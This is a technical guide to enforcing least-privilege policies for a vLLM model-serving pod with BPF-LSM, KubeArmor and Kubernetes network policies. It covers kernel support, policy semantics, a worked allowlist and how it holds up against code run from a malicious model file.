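On 10 September 2019, KP Singh, an engineer at Google, proposed attaching eBPF programs to LSM hooks, under the name Kernel Runtime Security Instrumentation (KRSI). At the time, an organisation had to change the kernel's audit system and the tools around it to log a new kind of suspicious event, and also had to change a security module if it wanted to block the event. With KRSI, one eBPF program could do both, and administrators could install it on a running machine.

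Few kernel developers objected to the aim, but they disagreed about speed. The kernel reached each security module through an indirect call, which looks up the address to jump to when the call is made. Protections against Spectre, a flaw in many processors, had made these calls slow. Singh didn't want them to slow down every hook when most had no eBPF program attached, so his fourth version, in February 2020, bypassed the normal mechanism for calling modules. Casey Schaufler, who had done much of the work on that mechanism, objected to giving one module special treatment.

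Edge reports that the kernel developer Kees Cook proposed the compromise. KRSI would first use the ordinary, slower mechanism, and developers would then try to make that mechanism faster for every module. BPF-LSM became part of Linux 5.7 on those terms later in 2020. In conference slides from that year, the overhead was about 4% in a test that only repeated one simple system call, so the effect on a real model server should be smaller. The faster mechanism, which replaces most of the indirect calls with direct ones, did not arrive until Linux 6.12.

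### Where it is switched on

BPF-LSM works only if it is compiled into the kernel and enabled at boot. The kernel must be built with `CONFIG_BPF_LSM=y` and with BTF, a table of the kernel's data types that the verifier uses to check LSM programs. The list of security modules that the kernel starts at boot must also include `bpf`. `CONFIG_LSM` sets the default list, and an administrator can override it with the boot parameter `lsm=`. The parameter replaces the whole list, so setting only `lsm=bpf` switches off AppArmor. The loader also needs powerful capabilities, including `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_MAC_ADMIN`, which container runtimes don't give to ordinary containers.

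Most major distributions now start BPF-LSM by default. In a September 2026 patch for Ubuntu, the kernel developer Matt Bobrowski listed Red Hat Enterprise Linux, Fedora, SUSE, Debian, Arch and Oracle's kernel as doing so. Older releases may differ. A 2020 comment in the Launchpad bug report *kernel: Enable CONFIG_BPF_LSM on Ubuntu* said that Debian 11 would include the module but leave it off. Oracle's *BPF-LSM Enabled at Boot* says that the UEK R7 kernel has started it by default since version 5.15.0-315.196.5, and that administrators previously had to use the boot parameter.

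Ubuntu is the exception. Version 26.04 includes BPF-LSM but doesn't start it, according to *append bpf to CONFIG_LSM* (Bobrowski, 2026). Ubuntu's developers left it off because of the indirect calls, but Bobrowski argued that Linux 6.12 had removed that reason. Ubuntu's kernel team rejected his patch on 4 September because it wasn't threaded with its cover email, and he resubmitted it three days later.

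On a node without that change, an eBPF program attaches to an LSM hook without error but never runs. KubeArmor detects that BPF-LSM is missing and uses AppArmor instead, with some gaps in enforcement. A custom program might have no such fallback, and its operator could believe a policy was protecting the model server when it had never refused an operation.

Managed Kubernetes services complicate this, because the cloud provider chooses the node's kernel and often its boot parameters. AccuKnox's *KubeArmor Support Matrix*, from the company that started KubeArmor, lists the modules through which KubeArmor can enforce policies on each service:

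| Service | Node operating system | Modules listed |
|---|---|---|
| Google GKE | Container-Optimized OS | BPF-LSM, AppArmor |
| Google GKE | Ubuntu | BPF-LSM, AppArmor |
| Microsoft AKS | Ubuntu | BPF-LSM, AppArmor |
| Amazon EKS | Bottlerocket | BPF-LSM |
| Amazon EKS | Ubuntu | AppArmor |
| Oracle OKE | Oracle UEK 7 or later | BPF-LSM |
| Red Hat OpenShift | RHEL 8.5 or later | BPF-LSM |

The matrix lists what KubeArmor supports, which is weaker evidence than a provider's own kernel settings. Its entries for Ubuntu on GKE and AKS seem to conflict with Bobrowski's account unless those providers change Ubuntu's boot list. An operator running Ubuntu on either service should check a node directly.

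The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` lists the security modules that a running kernel has started. If `bpf` is missing, no eBPF program on that node can refuse an operation through an LSM hook. If it is listed, an operator can test the policy by attaching it and trying a forbidden operation from a test pod. Bobrowski's test for the Ubuntu patch similarly opens a file and checks that the program runs, because a successful attachment doesn't prove that it will.

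## How does KubeArmor turn a Kubernetes policy into a kernel decision?

The operator describes the rules in a short text file, and KubeArmor translates them into table entries that its own eBPF programs look up. KubeArmor also loads those programs on every node and works out which processes belong to the model server each time Kubernetes starts a new copy. To protect a service-account token with BPF-LSM alone, the operator would have to write an eBPF program and do this work themselves.

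KubeArmor, a project started by the company AccuKnox, puts a Kubernetes-style policy format in front of security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux. These modules have protected individual machines for decades, but AccuKnox says they never caught on in Kubernetes because pods come and go constantly and the modules' policy languages are hard to learn.

The CNCF accepted KubeArmor at its Sandbox level on 16 November 2021, according to CNCF's *KubeArmor*. "Sandbox" here is the CNCF's maturity level for experimental or innovative projects early in their development. In May 2024 Barun Acharya, one of KubeArmor's developers, applied to move the project up to the next level, Incubation. His *KubeArmor Incubation Application* (Acharya, 2024) said that the first maintainers had come mainly from AccuKnox, but the project now had eight maintainers from four organisations. The CNCF marked the application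 ready for a reviewer in January 2025. In May 2026 KubeArmor's project page still listed it at the Sandbox level.

KubeArmor went from version 1.6.9 in February 2026 to 1.6.19 in early May. The changelog in NewReleases' *github kubearmor/KubeArmor v1.6.19* includes a fix for a verifier problem in the part that enforces policies through BPF-LSM.

### From a text file to a refusal

The following policy protects the token in every pod that carries the label `app: model-server`.

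```yaml
apiVersion: security.kubearmor.com/v1
kind: KubeArmorPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-token
  namespace: inference
spec:
  severity: 8
  message: "Attempt to open the service-account token"
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-server
  file:
    matchDirectories:
    - dir: /run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/
      recursive: true
  action:
    Block
```

The `namespace` in the fifth line is a Kubernetes namespace, a named division of the cluster, and is unrelated to the kernel namespaces that separate containers. The severity, from 1 to 10, and the message appear in alerts. The selector determines which pods the policy applies to, the `file` section describes what the rule covers, and the action determines how KubeArmor handles it.

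KubeArmor runs as a DaemonSet, so each node has its own copy of the KubeArmor daemon, a program that works in the background. Acharya (2022), in *Unraveling BPF LSM Superpowers*, described how the daemon and the eBPF programs divide the work:

1. The daemon gets the policy and the details of the node's pods from Kubernetes, and finds the pods whose labels match the selector.
2. An eBPF program cannot work with labels or container names. The daemon therefore asks the container runtime about each matching container and reduces the container to two numbers, which identify its process namespace and its mount namespace (its view of the file tree).
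3. Several policies may apply to the same container, and one may allow what another blocks. The daemon resolves such conflicts before it passes anything to the kernel.
4. The daemon writes the resulting rules to a map of maps. The outer map has an entry for each protected container, with the two namespace numbers as its key. The entry points to an inner map that holds the container's rules.
5. When an intruder's code tries to open the token, the kernel reaches the LSM hook and runs KubeArmor's eBPF program. The program reads the two namespace numbers of the current process and uses them to find the container's inner map.
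6. The program takes the resolved path of the file, pairs it with the path of the program that is trying to open it, and looks for a matching rule. It finds the Block rule and returns an error, so the kernel doesn't open the file.

KubeArmor also records the attempt. An example alert in its *FAQs* for a blocked program launch lists the policy, the program responsible (`zsh`), the program it tried to start (`/usr/bin/sleep`) and the result ("Permission denied").

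When a model server restarts, it gets new namespaces, so the daemon has to write a new entry for it. The operator doesn't have to change the policy, because the new pod has the same label.

### How the program searches the rules

Paths are awkward keys for a map. In KubeArmor's original design document, a hash function reduces each path to a 32-bit number, which is always the same for the same text. The daemon stores these hashes, and the eBPF program hashes each path it encounters and looks up the result. The path of a file and the path of the calling program can together take up 8,192 bytes, but an eBPF program's stack holds only 512, so the design keeps the full paths in separate buffers in kernel memory.

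Two different paths can have the same hash. The design allows 1,024 entries per container. When the map is full, each lookup of an unrelated path has about a one in four million chance of matching an entry.

A directory rule needs more than one entry, because the hash of a full path doesn't reveal which directory the file is in. For the token policy, the daemon would write an entry for the protected directory and a "hint" for each directory above it: `/`, `/run/`, `/run/secrets/` and `/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/`. When a process opens the token, the eBPF program hashes the path up to each slash in turn. It finds the four hints, then stops at the fifth slash, where it finds the protected directory.

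The hints also shorten the search for files that no rule covers. If vLLM opens a Python library under `/usr/lib/`, the program finds a hint for `/` but none for `/usr/`, so it stops checking directory rules after two lookups. A Python server opens thousands of such files as it starts.

### What a policy can contain

KubeArmor's *Policy Spec for Containers*, in its version of April 2024, describes five kinds of rule:

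| Section | What a rule matches | Possible use for a model server |
|---|---|---|
| `process` | Programs, by path, directory or pattern | Refuse to start a package manager |
| `file` | Files, by path, directory or pattern | Make the weights read-only |
| `network` | A protocol: TCP, UDP or ICMP | Refuse ICMP, which `ping` uses |
| `capabilities` | Named Linux capabilities | Refuse raw network packets |
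| `syscalls` | System calls, by name or by the path they act on | Log deletions of files |

The capability rules add little for a pod that meets Kubernetes' Restricted standard, which already requires dropping nearly all capabilities. The process and file rules matter more because they restrict behavior that the standard allows.

Three options refine these rules. `readOnly` lets processes read a file but not write to it, which is the access that serving requires for the weights. `ownerOnly` lets only the user who owns a file use it. `fromSource` ties a rule to the program that makes the request. In the specification's example, an Allow rule for `/bin/sleep` with `/bin/bash` as its source lets only bash start `sleep`. An operator could also let only the Python interpreter read the weights, so that a copying tool started by an intruder in the same container would fail to open them. Code that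 the intruder ran inside the Python process would still succeed, because the requesting program's path would be the interpreter's.

The selector normally covers every container in a pod, but a model server and a proxy that share a pod need different rules. Since version 0.7, a selector can also target a single container, according to KubeArmor's *v0.7 Release Blog* (2022).

KubeArmor compares rules with the path that the kernel has resolved, so a rule that names a symbolic link never matches. The FAQs give the example of `/usr/bin/python`, which on most systems links to a file with a version number in its name. If an operator writes a Block rule for the link, Python still runs, and the operator may never notice. With the same mistake in a strictly enforced allowlist, the model server can't start because the interpreter isn't on the list.

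Pattern rules are less dependable than exact paths because they use regular expressions, and how much of the syntax works depends on AppArmor. The specification therefore advises against pattern rules.

### What one Allow rule changes

A policy has one of three actions. Block refuses the operations the policy lists, Audit permits them but raises an alert, and Allow permits them. If a pod has only Block policies, any operation they don't list goes ahead. Once the pod has at least one Allow policy, KubeArmor treats the policies as an allowlist, and a setting called the default posture determines what happens to operations that aren't on it.

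KubeArmor's *Default Posture* describes two modes. In `block` mode KubeArmor refuses unlisted operations, and in `audit` mode it permits them and records what it would have refused. Suppose an intruder in a model server's container tries to start the shell `/usr/bin/dash`:

| Policies on the pod | Default posture | The shell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either | Starts |
| Block `/usr/bin/dash` | Either | Doesn't start |
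| Allow only the Python interpreter | `audit` | Starts, with an alert |
| Allow only the Python interpreter | `block` | Doesn't start |

A new installation behaves as the third row describes, because `audit` has been the default since version 0.7. An operator can therefore apply a careful allowlist without seeing an error and still have no protection. Saltzer and Schroeder would have preferred refusal as the default, but a first draft of an allowlist usually omits something the server needs, and in audit mode that causes an alert instead of an outage.

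An operator can change the posture for the whole cluster in KubeArmor's configuration, or for one Kubernetes namespace with an annotation:

```sh
kubectl annotate ns inference kubearmor-file-posture=block --overwrite
```

Files, network operations and capabilities each have their own posture. Program launches use the file posture, so this command enforces the allowlists for both files and programs but doesn't change the network posture. AccuKnox's *Proc white* demonstrates the command on DVWA, a deliberately vulnerable web application for security training. With the posture set to `block`, running `ping` from a shell in the pod fails with "Permission denied".

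A typo in the annotation can undo it, because KubeArmor replaces any value other than `block` or `audit` with the cluster-wide setting, which is `audit` on a standard installation.

Combining actions can be confusing too. In *Single policy to block everything expect few source*, a discussion on KubeArmor's GitHub page, a user asked how to allow access only to a few programs. Acharya replied that a rule that admits only `/bin/cat` both blocks and allows access, so changing the default posture would not turn it into an audit rule. The user still found the documentation confusing. An operator who wants to try such a rule first should do so on a spare pod.

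### System calls and network destinations

KubeArmor logs system calls but doesn't block them. According to the 2024 specification, rules in the `syscalls` section only audit, whatever action the policy gives. If an operator writes such a rule for `unlink`, the call that deletes a file, and sets the action to Block, KubeArmor will raise alerts but the files will still be deleted. It blocks operations at LSM hooks instead. To protect files from deletion, the operator needs a file rule, such as one with `readOnly`, and can use the pod's seccomp profile to block a system call altogether.

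This limit appears to remain in place. In July 2026, AccuKnox's *Syscall forensics* still used the Audit action for its system-call policy. It suggests that auditing could prevent an attacker from deleting large numbers of files, but an audit rule would only record the deletions. The NewReleases changelogs for versions 1.6.4, 1.6.9 and 1.6.19 do not mention blocking system calls.

The network rules in the 2024 specification match a protocol, not a destination. A model server needs TCP to receive requests, so an operator can't block TCP entirely. But a rule that allows TCP also allows a reverse shell to connect to an attacker's machine. KubeArmor's eBPF programs look up the protocol together with the calling program, so a policy can allow TCP for the Python interpreter and refuse it for a download tool. That policy still allows a reverse shell if the connection comes from the interpreter itself.

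Later versions may offer more network control. CNCF's *Cloud Native Live*, a notice for an AccuKnox presentation, lists "network policy enforcement" among the new features of version 1.5, and KubeArmor's draft announcement of that release mentions updated network rules. Neither explains whether a rule can specify an address. Operators should rely on a Kubernetes network policy to restrict destinations until they have tested this on their own version.

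### Nodes without BPF-LSM

One cluster can contain nodes with different security modules. Each KubeArmor daemon checks which modules are active on its node and translates the same policies into a form that one of them can enforce. On an Ubuntu node where BPF-LSM isn't active, it writes AppArmor profiles. KubeArmor's *Differentiation* presents this as an advantage over Kubernetes' own settings, which cannot use BPF-LSM and require the operator to know in advance whether a pod will run on a node with AppArmor or SELinux.

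AppArmor still provides inline enforcement, which refuses an operation before it takes effect, but some rules stop working. For a model server, the most serious loss concerns `fromSource` rules, which give one program different rules from the rest of the container. KubeArmor's *Limitations of AppArmor based Enforcement* (2023) explains that AppArmor attaches a profile to each process, so KubeArmor writes a sub-profile for that program, and the process has to switch to it when the program starts. If the pod description contains `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`, the kernel marks the container's processes so that they cannot gain permissions by starting another program. The mark also prevents the switch, because the new profile might grant more than the old one.

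Kubernetes' Restricted standard requires `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`. An operator who follows the standard on an AppArmor node therefore loses KubeArmor's `fromSource` rules, such as one that lets only the Python interpreter read the weights. Rules without a source, like the token policy, still work. AppArmor's developers were discussing a fix when KubeArmor's maintainers described the problem in March 2023, so an operator with current versions should test whether it persists. Giving up the setting to get the rules back would weaken security overall, because the setting protects the node against a whole class of attacks.

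ICMP rules also fail under AppArmor but work under BPF-LSM, according to the FAQs. Pattern rules may work under AppArmor but fail under BPF-LSM. AppArmor has long supported wildcards, but the BPF-LSM version did not yet support them when Acharya described it in 2022. A policy tested on one kind of node may therefore behave differently when Kubernetes moves the pod to another kind.

KubeArmor uses SELinux only to protect the node itself, not the containers. On a node with SELinux alone, or with no usable module, KubeArmor still accepts a Block policy and reports violations but doesn't block them. The command `karmor probe` lists each node's active security module and shows "Container Security: false" where KubeArmor cannot enforce policies on containers. KubeArmor's maintainers offer a script that enables BPF-LSM or AppArmor, but it restarts the nodes, so every model on them goes offline until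 its server reloads the weights.

### ModelArmor

ModelArmor applies KubeArmor to AI workloads. It began at AccuKnox, whose customers worried about what the company's AI chatbot might do with their data. As of February 2025, the project's public page, KubeArmor's *ModelArmor*, offered example policies and demonstrations but no separate software release. One demonstration shows KubeArmor stopping code hidden in a pickle file. Google Cloud sells an unrelated service called Model Armor, which inspects a model's input and output text (*Secure a serving workload on GKE with Model Armor*).

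By November 2026, AccuKnox was presenting ModelArmor as a product for model servers such as vLLM and Triton and for agents built with tools such as LangGraph. AccuKnox's *ModelArmor* names KubeArmor as the product's sandboxing engine, so ModelArmor's rules can control the same things on a node as any other KubeArmor policy. AccuKnox adds automated red teaming, which simulates attacks such as malicious models and prompt injections before deployment.

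The argument for using KubeArmor with models from unknown sources is sound but limited. Nobody can fully inspect a model's weights for a hidden trigger, but a policy can limit which files and programs the server can use if one is activated. In one of AccuKnox's examples, a Keras model contains a layer that runs the attacker's code, and the policy stops that code from writing scripts to `/tmp` or installing Python in the container.

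ModelArmor's rules for CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, are more specific to AI. An operator can list the programs that may open the CUDA libraries and block all others, which would hinder a cryptocurrency miner that an intruder started as a separate program. KubeArmor's rules cannot fulfill the project page's promise to restrict model processes to "authorized computations", because the kernel can observe little of what a process computes on the GPU once it has access. The 2024 policy language also has no rule for the promised limits on processor time and memory, which Kubernetes sets through cgroups.

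Some of the attacks AccuKnox lists don't involve the operating system. In one, an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a handwritten 2 so that the model reads it as a 5. AccuKnox acknowledges that ordinary container security fails here because the model and the container remain unchanged, and it proposes input validation and anomaly detection instead. A KubeArmor policy would permit every system call in that attack, since the server is only classifying a picture.

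## What does a least-privilege policy for a model server look like, and which attack steps does it stop?

A policy for a model server begins with a list of what the server uses in normal operation. In this example, vLLM serves one language model from a pod with one NVIDIA GPU. The operator has downloaded the model in advance, accepts only text from users and gives the model no tools. Each choice shortens the list. If users could send image links, for instance, the server would need to connect to outside addresses.

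### What the server needs

| Resource | Location in the example | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter, vLLM and libraries | `/usr/` | Read and run |
| Model weights | `/models/` | Read |
| Caches | `/home/vllm/` | Read and write |
| Temporary files | `/tmp/` | Read and write |
| Shared memory | `/dev/shm/` | Read and write |
| GPU device files | `/dev/` | Read and write |
| Port for requests | TCP 8000 | Accept connections |
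| Compilers | `/usr/` | Run, unless the operator prepares the GPU code in advance |

The official image runs as root by default for backward compatibility, according to vLLM's *Using Docker*. It also includes an unprivileged user, `vllm`, with user ID 2000 and group ID 0, whose files belong under `/home/vllm`. Group 0 is also named "root", but its members get only the group's file permissions, not the root user's powers.

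vLLM's processes exchange data through shared memory, especially when they split a model across several GPUs. The Docker instructions offer a flag that gives the container the host's own shared memory. vLLM's *Using Kubernetes* has a tighter arrangement for NVIDIA GPUs, a memory-backed volume of up to 2 gigabytes at `/dev/shm` that belongs to the pod alone.

vLLM's developers warn that the server loads cached files without checking their integrity, and that some of the formats can run code. Anyone who can write to the cache may therefore be able to run code in the server when it next loads those files. A file rule cannot remove this risk because the server itself has to write to the cache. The operator can reduce the risk by giving each server its own cache volume and restoring that volume from a clean copy after a suspected break-in.

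### GPU device files

The NVIDIA driver provides one device file for each GPU and several that all GPUs share. NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities* shows seven on a machine with two GPUs, but a container usually gets fewer. In *Failed to initialize NVML*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user's container had four: `nvidia0`, `nvidiactl`, `nvidia-uvm` and `nvidia-uvm-tools`.

The worked policy permits all of `/dev/` because the device files a model server needs can change. On a node with eight GPUs, Kubernetes might give the pod `nvidia0` today and `nvidia5` after a restart, so a rule that names only `/dev/nvidia0` could block the server from its GPU. If the operator has divided a GPU into smaller ones using NVIDIA's MIG feature, the server also needs files under `/dev/nvidia-caps/`. The policy leaves the choice of GPU to Kubernetes and the container runtime. The runtime adds the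 device files to the container and uses the container's cgroup to control which devices its processes can open.

Because of that second control, a GPU can fail even when the permissions on its device files look correct. In the forum thread, every user in the container could read and write all four files, but the GPU still stopped working after some hours or days. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* attributes the error message in the thread's title to updates that remove the container's cgroup access. On some systems, reloading the configuration of systemd, the node's service manager, is enough to cause the error.

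An operator who had just started enforcing a policy might blame KubeArmor when a container loses access to its GPU. KubeArmor records what it blocks, so its alerts should show whether the policy was responsible. Restarting the container restores access. To prevent the problem, NVIDIA recommends adding GPUs through the Container Device Interface, a common format for describing devices to container runtimes. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* explains how to set it up.

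### Compilers at run time

The compiler is the hardest item on the list. vLLM compiles some of its GPU code on the machine where it runs, to suit the particular model and GPU. This avoids a gigantic download but requires development tools such as `gcc` and `nvcc` in the image, according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Why using devel image to build final vLLM docker image?*. The reply lists torch.compile, Triton and FlashInfer as components that compile code this way. Triton here is a compiler for GPU code, unrelated to NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server.

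The policy must allow more than `gcc` and `nvcc` themselves. `gcc` starts an assembler and a linker. FlashInfer runs `nvcc` through the build tool ninja, which starts each command through `/bin/sh`. An allowlist that lets FlashInfer compile must therefore permit a shell, although a `fromSource` rule could allow only ninja to start it.

The command `vllm download-kernels` installs prebuilt GPU kernels, which can remove FlashInfer's need to compile. These kernels are GPU routines, unrelated to the Linux kernel. Without them, vLLM downloads and compiles routines at startup, which can add several minutes on recent GPUs. The prebuilt kernels must match the installed version of FlashInfer, so the operator has to run the command again after each upgrade.

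Triton may still need a C compiler. In *Build VLLM without installing gcc?*, a user tried to serve a Llama model from a small image they had built without one. The server stopped with "Failed to find C compiler" while Python was importing code for Mamba, a different kind of model. A reply suggests the flag `--enforce-eager`, which vLLM's documentation says turns off torch.compile and CUDA graphs (a way of replaying GPU work). The flag might not have helped, because Triton looked for the compiler before either was used.

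The worked example uses two pods to avoid running compilers in the serving pod. A preparation pod, whose label the policy doesn't match, runs the same image once on the same type of GPU and fills the cache volume, which the serving pod then mounts. vLLM's Docker instructions recommend a similar volume to speed up later starts. The example's volume covers all of `/home/vllm`, because Triton and FlashInfer may keep caches outside vLLM's own cache directory. *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?* includes a log in which FlashInfer writes to `~/.cache/flashinfer`.

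Under this arrangement, the server can't compile GPU routines that the preparation run didn't produce. If a request needs one, the request or the whole server may fail. An operator who can't accept that risk must add the compilers to the allowlist.

### The pod around the policy

vLLM's own Kubernetes example for NVIDIA GPUs would not work with a strict allowlist. It starts the server by running `/bin/sh` with the `vllm` command as text, so a policy without a shell should refuse the container's first command. The example also switches on `--trust-remote-code`, which lets Python code from the model's repository run, and passes a Hugging Face access token as an environment variable. Code inside the server can read that token from memory without opening a credentials file. Other processes with the same user ID may be able to read it through `/proc`.

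Vendors can package the same software with stricter defaults. Intel's vLLM container runs as a non-root user, starts the engine without a shell and blocks code from the model's repository unless the model needs it.

The serving pod in the worked example needs no Hugging Face token, because the weights are already on a volume. The fragment below shows the settings that differ from an ordinary pod. It leaves out the four volume definitions and the container settings from the Restricted standard, such as dropping all capabilities.

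```yaml
metadata:
  labels:
    app: model-server
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 2000
    runAsGroup: 0
    fsGroup: 0
  containers:
  - name: server
    image: registry.example/vllm-with-kernels:1
    command: ["vllm", "serve", "/models/chat"]
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 1
    volumeMounts:
    - {name: weights, mountPath: /models, readOnly: true}
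    - {name: caches, mountPath: /home/vllm}
    - {name: shm, mountPath: /dev/shm}
    - {name: scratch, mountPath: /tmp}
```

### The allowlist policy

The following policy is an illustration, not a tested configuration. Its paths assume an image based on Ubuntu with Python 3.12.

```yaml
apiVersion: security.kubearmor.com/v1
kind: KubeArmorPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-server-allowlist
  namespace: inference
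spec:
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-server
  process:
    matchPaths:
    - path: /usr/local/bin/vllm
    - path: /usr/bin/python3.12
  file:
    matchDirectories:
    - {dir: /usr/, recursive: true, readOnly: true}
    - {dir: /etc/, recursive: true, readOnly: true}
    - {dir: /sys/, recursive: true, readOnly: true}
    - {dir: /models/, recursive: true, readOnly: true}
    - {dir: /proc/, recursive: true}
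    - {dir: /dev/, recursive: true}
    - {dir: /home/vllm/, recursive: true}
    - {dir: /tmp/, recursive: true}
  action:
    Allow
```

The policy blocks nothing until the operator sets the namespace's file posture to `block`.

The `process` section permits two programs, the Python script `/usr/local/bin/vllm` and its interpreter, because the kernel checks both when a process launches a script. vLLM's workers are more copies of the interpreter, so they need no separate rule. Shells, package managers, download tools and compilers cannot start, even if they are in the image.

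In the `file` section, the `readOnly` rules cover files the server reads but has no reason to change. `/usr/` holds the interpreter and libraries, and `/etc/` holds configuration such as the list of user accounts. The kernel generates the contents of `/sys/` and `/proc/`, which programs read to learn about the processor, memory and GPUs. The policy leaves `/proc/` writable because some libraries label their threads by writing there, and the container's ordinary protections still apply there. The rule for `/models/` repeats the volume's read-only setting, so one mistake in the pod description doesn't make the weights writable.

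The server can read and write files in `/home/vllm/` and `/tmp/`, including any program an intruder saves there. The intruder can't launch that program directly, because only the `process` section controls which programs can be launched.

No rule covers `/run/`, where Kubernetes places service-account tokens, so KubeArmor blocks access to every file there. Published examples often allow more file access. The web-server policies in AccuKnox's *Process Whitelisting* and KubeArmor's *deployment guide* strictly limit which programs can run but allow access to every file under `/`. With a similar policy on a model server, an intruder couldn't start a shell but could read a mounted credential.

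The example policy contains no patterns and no `fromSource` rules, which avoids two of the differences between BPF-LSM and AppArmor nodes. It probably still omits something, such as the helper programs that Triton may start to locate the GPU driver's library or check a tool's version, even when its cache is full. The operator would have to decide whether to allow each one.

### A network policy for destinations

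The KubeArmor policy has no `network` section. Such a section could limit TCP to certain programs, but the only interpreter that can run in this container is the one the server runs on, and it needs TCP.

Such a rule does little to restrict destinations, as a test by AccuKnox shows. AccuKnox's *Network Access* gives a policy that permits TCP and UDP only for the download tool `wget`. In the test, described in AccuKnox's *Net acc*, another download tool, `curl`, failed, but `wget` connected to GitHub and fetched a file.

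KubeArmor may be able to restrict destinations through a separate policy type, `KubeArmorNetworkPolicy`. The blog post *Kubernetes Runtime Enforcement with KubeArmor* shows one that blocks outgoing TCP connections to port 1337. The worked example instead uses Kubernetes' own network policy, which doesn't depend on KubeArmor's version.

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
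  name: model-server
  namespace: inference
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-server
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: gateway
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

The `ingress` rule lets only pods with the label `app: gateway` connect, and only to port 8000. No other pod can reach the port that PyTorch may open for communication between vLLM's processes. The processes can still reach it because they share the pod's internal network interface. Kubernetes' health checks should also still work, because they come from the node and network plugins normally let a node reach its own pods.

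The policy lists `Egress` but has no egress rules, so the server can't open connections to anything outside the pod. The server can still answer the gateway because replies use the connection the gateway opened.

The gateway has to serve as the reverse proxy that vLLM's developers recommend. Port 8000 also serves paths that need no API key, and on some servers these include `/pause`, which stops the model from answering, and `/update_weights`, which can change its behaviour. Neither KubeArmor nor the network policy checks the path of a web request, so only the proxy can block these requests while letting ordinary questions through.

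If users could send links to pictures, the operator would have to allow some outgoing connections. A standard network policy identifies destinations by address or pod label, not domain name, so the operator could send this traffic through an outgoing proxy and list permitted sites with vLLM's `--allowed-media-domains` option. vLLM's developers also suggest setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0` so that a permitted site can't redirect the server to a forbidden one. They are especially concerned about links to `169.254.169.254`, where a machine can get information about itself from many cloud providers, sometimes including credentials.

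Both policies select the pod by its label, so a misspelled label would leave the server with neither. A second network policy can guard against only the loss of the first network policy. Rapid7's *Improve posture with Network Policies and Seccomp Profiles* gives an example that uses an empty selector to cover every pod in the namespace and blocks all incoming connections that no other policy permits. An operator can do the same for outgoing connections.

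These rules may not work for pods that share the node's network, because many network plugins can't tell such a pod's traffic from the node's own. vLLM's Kubernetes example for AMD GPUs runs its pod on the node's network, turns off the system-call filter, and adds a capability for tracing other processes. Operators should check whether their server needs any of these settings before copying the example.

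### An attack on the example

Suppose the operator has loaded a malicious pickle file, and the attacker's code is now running inside the server's Python process. The table covers five steps the attacker might try next, assuming both policies work as intended.

| Attempted step | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start a shell, `/usr/bin/dash` | KubeArmor `process`: the shell isn't listed | Refused |
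| Read a service-account token under `/run/secrets/` | Pod setting: Kubernetes mounts no token. If someone mounts one later, KubeArmor `file`: `/run/` isn't listed | Nothing to read, or refused |
| Save a program in `/tmp/` and launch it | KubeArmor `file` permits the saving. KubeArmor `process`: the new program isn't listed | Saved, but not launched |
| Connect to an unknown host | Network policy: no egress rule | Blocked |
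| Read the weights and users' requests in Python, inside the server process | KubeArmor `process` and `file` permit the interpreter and the weights. Reading the process's own memory passes no check | Permitted |

The first step matters because many attacks begin with it. The malicious Qwen2 imitation that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face opened a reverse shell. In the example pod, the shell wouldn't start and the connection to the attacker would fail, so either policy alone should have stopped the attack. The malicious fine-tuning add-on in the same study stole data, which Python can do without launching another program, so the network policy would be the important one there.

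When KubeArmor blocks an action, it returns an error to the attacker's code, which can keep running and try something else. The model may even finish loading and answer questions normally, so the operator has to read the alerts to learn that the server is compromised.

The last step succeeds because the attacker's code does only what the server is allowed to do, using the same interpreter. The policies still make this step less useful to the attacker, since the code can't easily send the weights to an outside machine. But it could alter the model's answers or use the GPU for its own computations.

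### A published policy that seems to miss its target

AccuKnox's *ModelArmor Use Case* gives a KubeArmor policy for a PyTorch workload, a Python script that trains a small neural network on random numbers. The policy is supposed to block unauthorised access to the sensitive system files `/etc/shadow`, which holds hashed passwords, and `/etc/passwd`, which lists user accounts.

The policy lists both files in its `process` section with the action Block. According to KubeArmor's specification, that section covers executables, the programs that a process may launch. The rules would therefore stop an intruder from running the password file as a program, but not from reading it.

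Reads fall under the policy's `file` section, which covers everything in `/etc/`. The action there is Audit, so KubeArmor appears to log reads of the two files without blocking them. This is uncertain because the policy ends with a general action, Block, and the specification doesn't explain which action applies when a rule has its own. AccuKnox's *File forensics* supports the view that the rule's own action applies. Its policy has Allow as the general action and Audit on individual rules, and its stated purpose is to record which files a workload accesses.

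To block reads of the scrambled passwords, the policy would need a rule like this:

```yaml
  file:
    matchPaths:
    - path: /etc/shadow
  action:
    Block
```

Adding `/etc/passwd` would be riskier, because ordinary programs read that file to look up a user's name or home directory.

Even the corrected rule would protect little of value, because container images rarely contain real passwords. The policy doesn't restrict shells, credentials or outgoing connections. The guide also exposes the pod through a load balancer, although the script never listens on a port. Removing the load balancer would apply least privilege more simply than anything in the policy.

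The guide's instructions end when the operator applies the policy. They don't include a test of whether the rule works, such as trying to read `/etc/shadow` from inside the pod.

### Testing each rule by breaking it

An operator can test a rule only by attempting what it forbids. The US National Security Agency's *policy tutorial* has the reader apply a rule that forbids the harmless program `sleep`, then run `sleep` and check that it fails. If `sleep` still runs, the tutorial advises reloading the shell and trying again, so a single attempt can give the wrong result.

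In the worked example, the operator can't open a shell in the pod to run such tests, because the policy refuses shells to everyone. This also makes it harder to investigate ordinary faults. The tests have to go through Python, preferably in a separate test pod with the same label and settings:

```sh
# Should fail: the shell isn't on the allowlist
kubectl exec -n inference test-server -- /usr/bin/dash -c true

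# Should fail: no file rule covers /run/
kubectl exec -n inference test-server -- python3.12 -c \
  "open('/run/secrets/dummy/key').read()"

# Should fail: the copied program isn't on the allowlist
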